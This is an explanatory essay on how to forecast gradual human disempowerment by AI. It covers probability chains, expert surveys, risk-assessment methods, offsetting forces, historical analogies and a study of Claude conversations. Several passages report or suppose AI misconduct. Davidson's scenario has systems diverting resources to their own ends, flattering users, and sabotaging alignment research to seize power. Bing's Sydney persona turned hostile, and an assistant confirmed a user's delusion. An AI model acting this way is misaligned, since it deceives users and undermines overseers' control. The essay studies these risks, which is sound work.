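The estimate for a chain of steps can depend heavily on whether the uncertainties about the steps are related. Suppose a chain has three steps, and the forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average for each step is 0.5. If the three uncertainties are unrelated, the average product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If one unknown fact makes all three probabilities high or all three low, the product is 0.729 half the time and 0.001 the other half, so the average is 0.365, about three times as high.

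| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Product | Chance if unrelated | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| One | 0.009 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Two | 0.081 | 3/8 | 0 |
| All three | 0.729 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Average product | | 0.125 | 0.365 |

The forecaster's average for each step is the same in both cases, but the shared cause makes the outcome almost three times as likely.

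A forecaster who estimates each step by supposing that the earlier ones have happened, and updates fully on that, will allow for the shared cause automatically. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the chance that the high probabilities are the right ones rises to 90%, because the step is nine times as likely under them. The second step's probability therefore rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the second step happens too, the third step's probability rises to about 0.89. Multiplying 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 gives 0.365 again. A forecaster who uses 0.5 for all three steps has ignored the evidence from the earlier ones.

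A shared cause can also make the outcome less likely than multiplying the steps' average probabilities would suggest. Suppose there are two steps, and the shared cause is equally likely to give the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, or the reverse. Each step's probability averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but the outcome's probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both cases.

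### Adding and merging steps

Carlsmith also worries that the answer may depend on the number of steps, because people hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. If someone never goes above 90%, their estimate can't exceed about 35% for a chain of ten steps or about 12% for twenty, even if every step is practically certain. A sceptic could therefore make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. A worried person could make a conclusion look too likely by treating "AI takes most jobs and people lose their influence for ever" as one step, which hides several conditions that must all hold.

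As a check, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as predictions that things would go well. He admits these checks do little to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps.

A 2022 contest essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, is a slightly better check because it draws on other people's answers. It surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Respondents gave probabilities for six steps similar to Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds AGI. They also estimated directly how likely AGI was to escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

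The average direct answer was 23.2%, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Splitting the question into steps lowered the estimate by about a fifth to a quarter. This could be because people assigned too low a probability to nearly certain steps, or because their direct answers included routes to the outcome that the six steps left out.

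The survey also shows how decomposition can locate a disagreement. The experts' answers were close to the whole group's on most steps. The two differed mainly on whether a misbehaving AI system with the power to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. The experts put the probability of this at 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% for all respondents.

### Why the average can differ from the typical case

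The essay became known for a much lower number, 1.6%, which is the combined result of 5,000 simulated estimates. It argues that multiplying one average per step ignores how uncertain people are about each step. To include this uncertainty, it used a method from a 2018 paper on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. A program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The essay treats each result as the level of risk in one possible world. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

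Most of the results are low because one low answer makes the whole product low. If any step has a probability of 10%, the product can't exceed 10%. A few worlds have high answers at every step, and these raise the mean (the ordinary average) far above the median (the middle value). In the three-step example, when the steps are unrelated, half of the products are 0.009 or lower, but the mean is 0.125.

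The mean is the right summary for someone who wants to know how probable the outcome is. Suppose 200 patients arrive at a hospital with the same symptom. Half have a mild illness with a 1% risk of death, and half have a serious one with a 49% risk, but nobody can tell which patients have which illness. About 50 of the 200 will die, 1 from the mild illness and 49 from the serious one, so a patient's probability of dying is 25%, the mean of the two risks.

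The essay gets 1.6% by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying them together and taking a root, and then converting the result back into a probability. For the hospital, this method gives about 9%, so the staff would prepare for 18 deaths instead of 50.

The essay's results show that 1.6% is too low as an overall probability. If 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percentage points. The ordinary mean of the simulated worlds was about 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary means for each step gives nearly the same number, because the simulation draws each step independently. Uncertainty about unrelated steps changes how the risk is spread across possible worlds, but not the overall probability. The 18.7% is higher only because the essay averaged the answers for each step as odds.

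Geometric means are suitable for combining several experts' estimates of the same thing. But most of the essay's simulated worlds mix answers from different people, so they don't represent any one expert's opinion.

Picking each step's probability separately also assumes that the steps share no cause, and *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes its method as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". If people who give a high probability to one step tend to give high probabilities to the others, picking separately splits up their answers and produces too few high-risk worlds. Keeping each person's answers together would then raise the mean, as in the three-step example.

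The essay's practical advice is better than its main estimate. If the risk might be either very low or very high, research that shows which it is could be very valuable, and governments may need a different plan for each case, which a single average doesn't show. Similarly, a hospital that could tell the two illnesses apart would not give all 200 patients the same treatment.

### The chance that the whole argument is wrong

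A forecaster could judge every step carefully and still have the wrong chain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the possibility that the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | model right) × P(model right) + P(X | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

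Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

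Ord and colleagues think a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of papers in a large biomedical database would have been retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Other studies found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Hospital staff make dosing errors in roughly 1–2% of cases, even though the arithmetic is simple and lives depend on it.

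This correction matters most for very low estimates. Adding 0.001 percentage points barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it doubles an estimate of 0.001%. Suppose someone argues that gradual disempowerment has a 0.1% chance. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% chance of disempowerment if it is, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the original figure.

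A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If it also supports 0.1% and has a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments fail is 1%, and the overall probability falls to about 0.15%. But two arguments aren't independent if both rely on voters stopping any serious loss of influence, because one mistake about voters would undermine both.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: the general theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculation. For gradual disempowerment, the theory is that people keep much of their influence because institutions need them. The model consists of the steps and routes above, and the calculation is the multiplication. Suppose a forecaster thinks the theory has a 70% chance of being adequate, the model has a 60% chance of being adequate if the theory is adequate, and the arithmetic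 has a 99% chance of being correct. The whole argument then has about a 42% chance of being sound (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.99).

When an argument is this uncertain, the result depends mostly on how likely the forecaster thinks disempowerment would be if the argument is wrong. With both routes included, the chains gave up to 5%. If disempowerment would have a 10% chance when the argument is wrong, the total is 0.42 × 5% + 0.58 × 10% = 7.9%. If it would have only a 1% chance, the total is 2.7%. This correction can therefore raise or lower the estimate, whereas correcting a tiny estimate almost always raises it.

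### Methods from engineering and insurance

Engineers have broken risks into parts for decades. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could cause an accident and estimate how likely each one is. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. For a power grid, engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators, transformers and circuit breakers.

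In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this doesn't work directly for AI. A modern neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

In Wisakanto and colleagues' adapted version, an assessor checks an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world for hazards. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in society, chooses broad bands for its likelihood and severity, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Each band may cover a factor of ten, because the researchers think precise probabilities would be unjustified where past data are scarce or missing.

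Going through the system in this way makes it harder to forget a route, and writing down the assumptions lets other people check the reasoning. But wide probability ranges become much less informative when multiplied. If a forecaster knows only that each of three steps has a probability between 10% and 100%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

Starting from a single AI system is also awkward for gradual disempowerment, because the harm can come from many firms and regulators relying on such systems at once. An assessor could assume such widespread reliance, but testing one system would not show whether the assumption was true.

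Chin traces a pathway for gradual loss of control from a hazard, AI systems with general capabilities, to the resulting harm. Capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Chin assigns no probabilities and covers only one scenario, but the pathway is still useful for choosing where to act. Chin argues that because people want capable AI, much of the effort has to come later in the pathway, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. A generous public income would prevent the last step but could still leave people without influence, and a forecaster who used only this pathway would miss that possibility.

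*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from insurance. A US government programme on terrorism insurance has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Nothing like this had happened, but the detailed description gave insurers a specific event to cost.

Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often each event would happen and how much it would cost. Multiplying frequency by cost gives the expected annual loss. For example, an event that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $10 billion has an expected annual loss of $200 million. The teams repeat the process with new scenarios, so the estimate gradually extends beyond the kinds of disasters people have already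 seen.

This method is poorly suited to gradual disempowerment. The paper's model divides losses into slow changes and sudden jumps, and Carpenter and colleagues deliberately estimate only the jumps. They argue that regulators should concentrate on extreme surprises and that others can analyse slow changes separately, but they offer no method for that analysis. Underwriters could use the method to estimate the cost of a sudden event along the way, such as a market crash caused by automated trading, but not the harm from voters losing a little influence every year.

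Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can check an imagined loss against a real one. Their model assumes that the errors in underwriters' guesses average out to zero, which might be reasonable for many separate guesses about the cost of an explosion. It seems less reasonable for guesses about how a society would respond to losing control, because the underwriters could all share the same mistaken view of politics.

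### Which steps remain judgement

Forecasters have evidence for some steps in the chain leading to gradual disempowerment. They can check predictions about AI capabilities and employment within a few years, and use the results to improve their estimate of how much work AI will do by 2070. Government accounts show how much revenue comes from taxes on wages, but forecasters still have to judge at what point a state no longer needs its people.

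The later steps depend much more on judgement. Oil-rich states offer only partial evidence about whether people lose influence when governments need them less. No past cases show whether AI systems or a small group of people would hold the lost influence, or whether people could regain it from AI. Forecasters also have to judge whether they have missed a route, how strongly the steps share causes, and how likely the whole argument is to be wrong.

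In this example, the steps with the least evidence can also change the total the most. If AI were certain to do most paid work by 2070, the total would rise only from 3% to 3.75%. But two reasonable people who agreed on every other step could put the chance that AI systems would hold the lost influence at 5% and 60%, which would make their totals 0.5% and 6%.

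## Why can a mechanism be well supported while its total effect stays uncertain?

Some of the processes behind gradual disempowerment are hardly in doubt. Employers replace workers with machines when the machines are cheaper, and states that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens. But evidence for a mechanism (a causal process by which AI use could produce a harm) often shows only that the process exists and the direction of its effect. This evidence doesn't make disempowerment nearly certain, because the aggregate outcome, meaning the total effect on society, depends on all the mechanisms together, the forces working against them and how people respond.

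A forecaster needs to know more than the mechanism to estimate its total effect. Suppose a study showed convincingly that unions win smaller pay rises at firms where AI can do the members' work. The study would not show how large the effect would be if AI could do that work at every firm, because dissatisfied workers can currently move to firms that still need them. It also would not show how the effect combines with others. Workers who can no longer strike effectively might have less money for political campaigns, or they might put more effort into politics.

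A third unknown is how people would respond. For example, voters might demand a law that gives employees seats on company boards. The last unknown is whether the total effect crosses the threshold for disempowerment, since workers could lose most of their bargaining power without society coming near that point.

### A 95% mechanism and a 16% outcome

A small model with invented numbers shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. Let people's collective influence today be 100 points, and call it disempowerment if AI costs them at least 50. A forecaster is 95% sure that replacing human work with AI reduces people's influence. If it does, the forecaster is still unsure about three things:

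- The direct loss is 20, 40 or 60 points, each equally likely.
- Other processes, such as changes in culture, either leave this loss as it is or make it half as large again, with equal probability.
- Offsetting forces, such as taxes, new laws and protest, cancel none of the resulting loss, half of it or four-fifths of it, each equally likely.

This gives 18 equally likely combinations. In one of them, the direct loss is 40 points, cultural change raises it to 60, and offsetting forces halve it to 30. Only three combinations reach 50 points, and in all three nothing offsets the loss. The probability of disempowerment is therefore 0.95 × 3/18, or about 16%.

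The forecaster can then ask how much the answer would change if research settled one of the unknowns:

| What the forecaster learns | Probability of disempowerment |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% |
| The mechanism certainly exists | 17% |
| The direct loss is 20, 40 or 60 points | 0%, 16% or 32% |
| Other processes add nothing, or add half | 11% or 21% |
| Offsetting forces cancel none, half or four-fifths | 48%, 0% or 0% |

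More evidence that the mechanism exists would barely change the estimate. Disproving it would reduce the estimate to zero, but the forecaster gives that only a 5% chance. The estimate depends most on the offsetting forces and almost as much on the threshold, although the threshold is a matter of definition. The probability is 42% with a threshold of 30 points and 5% with a threshold of 70 points.

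Offsetting forces matter so much here partly because their range in the model is so wide. That seems fair for gradual disempowerment, because researchers can study one firm at a time how AI replaces work, but the strength of the response depends on political decisions that nobody has made yet.

### What could offset gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson has described several offsetting forces in detail. He thinks it is much more likely that a few people will gain extreme power than that all humans will lose their influence.

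The first is ownership. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but people still own the companies and machines. As long as AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can use AI to invest it well. If AI systems earn wages, developers can quickly build more computers to run more of them, and competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving the AI systems nothing to save. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so ownership protects humanity's total share of income much better than most people's individual shares.

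Davidson thinks governments could spread that income by taxing AI earnings at more than 50% and giving the money to people. They could also give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that their income didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

People would also keep their power as consumers. AI might make most films, news and music, but people with money would still choose what to watch, read and listen to. Those who became hooked on harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and Davidson expects others to copy people who were flourishing.

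Finally, leaders could ask AI for truthful advice. If they learned that they would lose power under current policies, they would have a strong selfish reason to change course. Davidson thinks agreement should be fairly easy because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly. All this assumes that AI systems are aligned well enough to give honest answers.

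These forces depend on one another, so they offer less protection than four separate safeguards would. Ownership is worth something only while a state enforces property rights, and taxation helps people only if the state is willing to share the proceeds. Losing capital is also harder to recover from when nobody can earn a wage, just as a retired person who loses his pension may have nothing else to live on. Consumer demand is a weak check if AI-made culture shapes what consumers want.

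Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. The comparison is limited because English kings lost much of their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, and people would notice if they lost their influence that way.

#### Davidson's best case for the opposite view

Davidson also tried to construct the most convincing story in which everyone loses influence. The story has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI models for particular markets. The AI systems do not seek power, but they do not fully serve their users either. Firms that use them anyway outcompete firms that hold back.

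People then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. They come to think that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that the world 20 years from now is none of their concern. They prefer AI advisers that play down the danger, so companies gradually stop selling advisers that don't. A minority sees what is happening, but has to use the same systems to keep its share of wealth, and that share shrinks.

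Governments can't agree to stop because they can't check each other's promises. Checking would require one country's AI to inspect the data and code behind the other's, and neither government allows this because the inspector might steal secrets. By the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give them a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of the resources to the systems' own ends. People have less motive to resist because nobody has to die.

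Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected, but still thinks such large changes are unlikely. He notes that radical cultural change often happens as an older generation dies, and he does not expect that to happen here. He also doubts that AI would stay moderately misaligned for long, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment research while the story unfolds. If those systems were fairly trustworthy, they would help to fix their remaining faults. If they were sabotaging the research, the danger would be the familiar one of AI systems seizing power.

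In another version, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers reward it. Davidson also considers this version coherent, but he doubts it mainly because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check. Truthful advice is the least secure of his four forces because it requires developers to be able to build honest systems, companies to sell them and leaders to listen.

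### Feedback that checks the harm

Davidson's forces operate mainly through markets, taxes and deals between leaders. Jedlička looks at what everyone else might do, and argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment contain only one kind of feedback. Feedback occurs when the result of a process affects the process. It can reinforce the process, as when one frightened person in a crowd runs and others follow, or check it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room.

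*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a purely reinforcing loop, in which each step speeds up the next and nothing slows any of them down. Outrage determines which issues get attention and resources, which leaves institutions less able to deliberate. They then delegate more to AI, and the values built into its decisions become hard to change. This makes institutions even less able to resist outrage. People still vote and governments still pass budgets, but AI makes the decisions that matter.

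Jedlička objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment*, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people would fight back. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI, and some activists have tried to corrupt the data that companies use to train it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

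Resistance would also vary between countries. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's tradition of employment protection might soften the shock of job losses, while China's government can control how companies use AI. He therefore thinks countries are more likely to follow different paths than to all lose influence to AI in the same way.

The forecast itself could change the outcome. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A forecast of disempowerment could do the opposite by alarming people into preventing it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development.

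All this is good evidence that people resist but much weaker evidence that they succeed, so resistance is another well-supported mechanism whose total effect is unknown. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. A failed revolt can even strengthen the people in power. He also warns of survivorship bias, because only societies that came through past technological upheavals can look back on them.

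Kulveit and colleagues argued that AI would weaken the institutions that check state power. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders to break up a protest, and AI surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it grew.

Attempts to strengthen one check can weaken another. If a state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read and believe. If citizens gain more power over the state to prevent this, AI-made culture can influence the state more by changing what citizens want. Companies that build AI also have a financial reason to oppose regulation, and competing governments have a reason not to impose it.

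Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, describes how people can lose sight of this problem in conversation. When he points out that people may lose their economic power, the usual reply is that the state will redistribute income. When he asks why the state would still care, people point to democratic institutions and culture. When he brings up cultural change, they suggest that the economy or the government might have a solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but the economy, the state and culture would all be relying less on people at the same time.

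This is a strong reason not to treat the checks as independent, but it does not prove that they would all fail. The checks weaken only as AI takes over human roles, so workers, voters and soldiers would still have most of their power in the early stages. Whether the checks hold depends largely on whether people use that power early, when the losses are still small and the benefits of AI are easy to see.

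The central question in the dispute is whether resistance grows or shrinks as people lose influence. The model above treated the size of the direct loss and the strength of the offsetting forces as independent. Suppose instead that larger losses provoke stronger resistance, as Jedlička's argument suggests, so that resistance always cancels four-fifths of a 60-point direct loss, half of a 40-point loss, and none of a 20-point loss. No net loss then reaches 50 points, and the probability of disempowerment falls from 16% to zero.

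Now suppose that larger losses disable the checks, so that a loss of 60 points meets no resistance and a loss of 20 points meets the strongest. The probability rises to 32%. Each size of loss and each strength of resistance is as likely as before, so the increase comes entirely from how they are paired.

### Three cases from history

Earlier forecasters faced the same gap between a mechanism and its total effect. Their errors went in different directions:

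| Case | Mechanism | Prediction | Measured total | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and ozone | Chlorine from these gases destroys ozone | Eventual global losses from about 2% to 20% | 40% loss over Antarctica in the spring of 1984 | The worst harm may be one that the models omit |
| Automation and employment | Machines take over human tasks | Lasting loss of work | Labour's share of US output stayed near 60% | An offsetting force can cancel most of the harm while its own cause lasts |
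| Social media feeds | Ranking by engagement can favour divisive posts | More polarised voters | Little change over three months in 2020 | A short test can miss a slow effect |

#### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, two chemists warned that sunlight would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine. Ozone there shields life from ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and passes it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine atom can then repeat the process, so a small amount of chlorine can destroy a lot of ozone. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter from the mid-1980s, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues treated this mechanism as established.

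The predicted total ozone loss was much less stable. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a US scientific panel had raised its estimate of the eventual loss from 7.5% to 16.5% in about three years. A British government report questioned the significance of such estimates. By 1984, a US estimate was down to 2–4%. Johnston and colleagues attribute most of these changes to better laboratory measurements and to reactions that earlier models had overlooked.

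Other gases made the total even harder to predict. When modellers raised only the amount of chlorine, to 8 parts per billion, they calculated ozone losses of about 3–9%. When they also doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth, the results ranged from a loss of 5.2% to a gain of 0.2%. One reason is that carbon dioxide cools the upper atmosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Johnston and colleagues note that nobody can change these gases one at a time in the real atmosphere. Nobody can change wages, laws or culture one at a time either.

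In May 1985, British scientists reported that 40% of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared between September and October of the previous year. Models had not predicted anything like this, and the scientists at first suspected that their instruments were faulty. Researchers later traced the loss to reactions that the models had left out, which occur on the surfaces of cloud particles in extremely cold polar air. The sceptics were right that the global estimates were unreliable, but the harm was more severe than the models had predicted.

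Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out these gases, in 1987. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The 16.5% estimate assumed that the world would keep using the gases, so nobody can ever check whether it was right. Similarly, if a forecast of gradual disempowerment prompted an effective response, nobody could check the forecast.

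A single year's data can also make the treaty look much more or less effective than it is. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the organisation's September 2026 bulletin. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reported that long-term recovery was still on track.

#### Automation and employment

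The Luddites were right that machines could do their work, and many weavers never recovered their former incomes. But two centuries of automation did not make human labour unnecessary. Labour's share of US output has held steady, even though machines now do most of what Americans were paid to do a century ago.

Kulveit and colleagues explain this by pointing out that earlier machines either made people more productive or took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. People moved into work the machines couldn't do. A calculator could multiply two numbers, but somebody still had to know which numbers to multiply and why.

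AI can increasingly do the kinds of work that people displaced by earlier automation moved into. Kulveit and colleagues draw on an argument by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may compete with people in nearly all intellectual work, including newly created jobs. If so, new jobs would absorb fewer displaced workers than they did in the past. Someone who cites the past two centuries as reassurance has to explain what people would still do better or more cheaply than AI.

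Job losses in one trade, however well documented, are therefore poor evidence of permanent mass unemployment. A steady average is also poor evidence that nobody suffered, because a weaver who lost his living in the 1820s gained nothing from office jobs created a century later. Labour's share of output measures income, which is only one source of influence.

#### Social media feeds and polarisation

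Social media companies rank posts in their feeds partly by how likely users are to react to them. Divisive posts often provoke reactions, so many people expected the feeds to make voters more hostile to the other side.

Around the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test this on users who agreed to take part. In one experiment, they replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In others, they removed reshared posts or reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources. Each experiment involved more than 20,000 Facebook users and lasted about three months. The changes clearly affected what people saw but had little or no measurable effect on polarisation.

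An experiment during the 2024 US campaign did find an effect. Researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days, which changed how warmly people felt towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This is compatible with the 2020 results, because the earlier experiments altered the feed more broadly instead of targeting hostile posts. Together, the results suggest that the mechanism is real, but that replacing the ranking system for a few months does little to reverse polarisation.

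### What a short experiment can miss

The 2020 experiments are strong evidence against the hypothesis that ranked feeds have a large effect on each user that fades within weeks of removing the feeds, but they are much weaker evidence about what a decade of such feeds did to the country.

Most participants had already used social media for years. If a smoker stops for three months and their lungs are still damaged, this doesn't show that smoking was harmless. Similarly, people who formed their political loyalties over a decade might keep them after their feed changes.

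The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users. Suppose politicians had become angrier because angry posts spread further. People with the new feed and people with the old one would have had the same politicians to vote for, so comparing the two groups would not detect this effect, however large it was. To measure it, researchers would have to change the feeds of entire countries and wait for politicians and newspapers to adapt.

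Slow effects can also be too small to detect at first. Suppose a three-month experiment can detect a change of one point on a 100-point scale, and the true effect over that time is 0.2 points. The experiment would give the same result whether the effect then stopped growing or continued at the same rate and reached 8 points in ten years. A longer study could distinguish between these cases, but the feeds would probably change several times before it ended.

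The same problem applies to the clinical study in which doctors became worse at finding tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support. Their skills might then have levelled off or kept declining. The study also could not cover people who had never learned to work without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people and firms will invest less in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, even if it can't do so yet. A hospital could therefore lose a skill because few young doctors learn it, even if the doctors who already have it don't get worse.

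### When small effects add up

Effects that are small in every study can still combine into a large total. Suppose ten separate changes each reduce people's influence by 5% of what remains. Together, they would remove about 40% of people's original influence, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60.

Interactions can raise the total further. Suppose AI directly reduces people's economic and political influence by 10 points each. Let k be the number of extra points they lose in one area for each point they lose in the other. If k is 0.5, the 10 points lost in each area lead to a loss of 5 more in the other, those 5 lead to a loss of 2.5 more, and so on. The total loss in each area is 10 / (1 − k), or 20 points.

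| k | Total loss in each area |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7 points |
| 0 | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 50 points |
| 0.9 | 100 points |

An economist who held politics constant would find a loss of 10 points in every row, and so would a political scientist who held the economy constant. Both would have measured their own part correctly, but if k were 0.8, people would lose five times as much in each area as either study suggested. The estimate is also least reliable where the danger is greatest, because a small error in k, such as using 0.9 instead of 0.8, doubles the total.

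When k is negative, losses in each area limit losses in the other, and people lose less than either study suggests. This could happen if workers who lost income voted for governments that restored it. Jedlička in effect argues that k may be negative, and Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could make it positive.

Reinforcing loops between AI and culture already exist on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users shared their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so the persona entered the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies could then slip into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting, though they describe the actual harm as small. The episode shows that AI output can shape culture, which can then shape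 AI, but it doesn't show how strong the loop might become.

The value of k can also change over time. Tobacco companies' political influence protected their profits for decades. Later, many governments taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking in public places, and public opinion turned against the industry. A study from the 1950s could not have measured this change, in which politics went from reinforcing the companies' economic power to limiting it.

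## What observations would raise or lower the estimate?

Forecasters have to keep revising their estimates because feedback loops and offsetting forces can change. How far an observation should move an estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the harm is coming divided by its probability if the harm is not coming. Even an alarming observation should not change the estimate if it is equally probable either way, because its ratio is then 1.

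The earlier five-step chain gave a 20% chance that most people will have lost most of their influence by 2100. As odds, that is 20 to 80, or 0.25. Suppose the forecaster expects graduate unemployment to rise this decade in 60% of the futures where people lose their influence and in 50% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. If unemployment does rise, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which is a probability of 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%.

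If the indicator doesn't rise, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the estimate falls to about 17%. If one result would raise the estimate, the other must lower it. A forecaster who would become more worried whatever the figures showed should have raised the estimate before looking at them.

Ten indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, can raise the estimate from 20% to about 61% if each adds independent information about whether the harm is coming, because their ratios then multiply to 1.2^10, or about 6.2. If all ten measure the same hiring slump, through graduate unemployment, job adverts, starting salaries and so on, a forecaster who has seen the first would expect the other nine to look bad whether or not people are going to lose their influence. The ratios for those nine are then close to 1, and the estimate stays near 23%.

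The chain also limits how far labour data can raise the estimate. These data mainly concern its first step, whether AI will do most paid work by 2070. Even if the forecaster became certain that it will, the estimate would rise only from 20% to 25%. To reach 61%, the forecaster would also need evidence that governments can manage without their citizens and that people then lose their influence.

### Conversations with an AI assistant

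*Who's in Charge?*, from January 2026, is the largest study of how AI affects individual users' independence. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves.

*Who's in Charge?* defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these problems. A visit to the doctor has this potential too, because the doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but whether the visit does harm depends on how the doctor behaves.

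The classifier rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| Type of distortion | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | A user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
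| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development. One sign that harm had happened was that users regretted sending messages the assistant had written. Many people who regret following advice never return to the conversation to say so, so the last column probably understates the true rates.

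The researchers classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Conversations about personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. For instance, as the models improved, fewer people would have had ordinary mistakes to complain about, so a larger share of ratings would have come from personal conversations.

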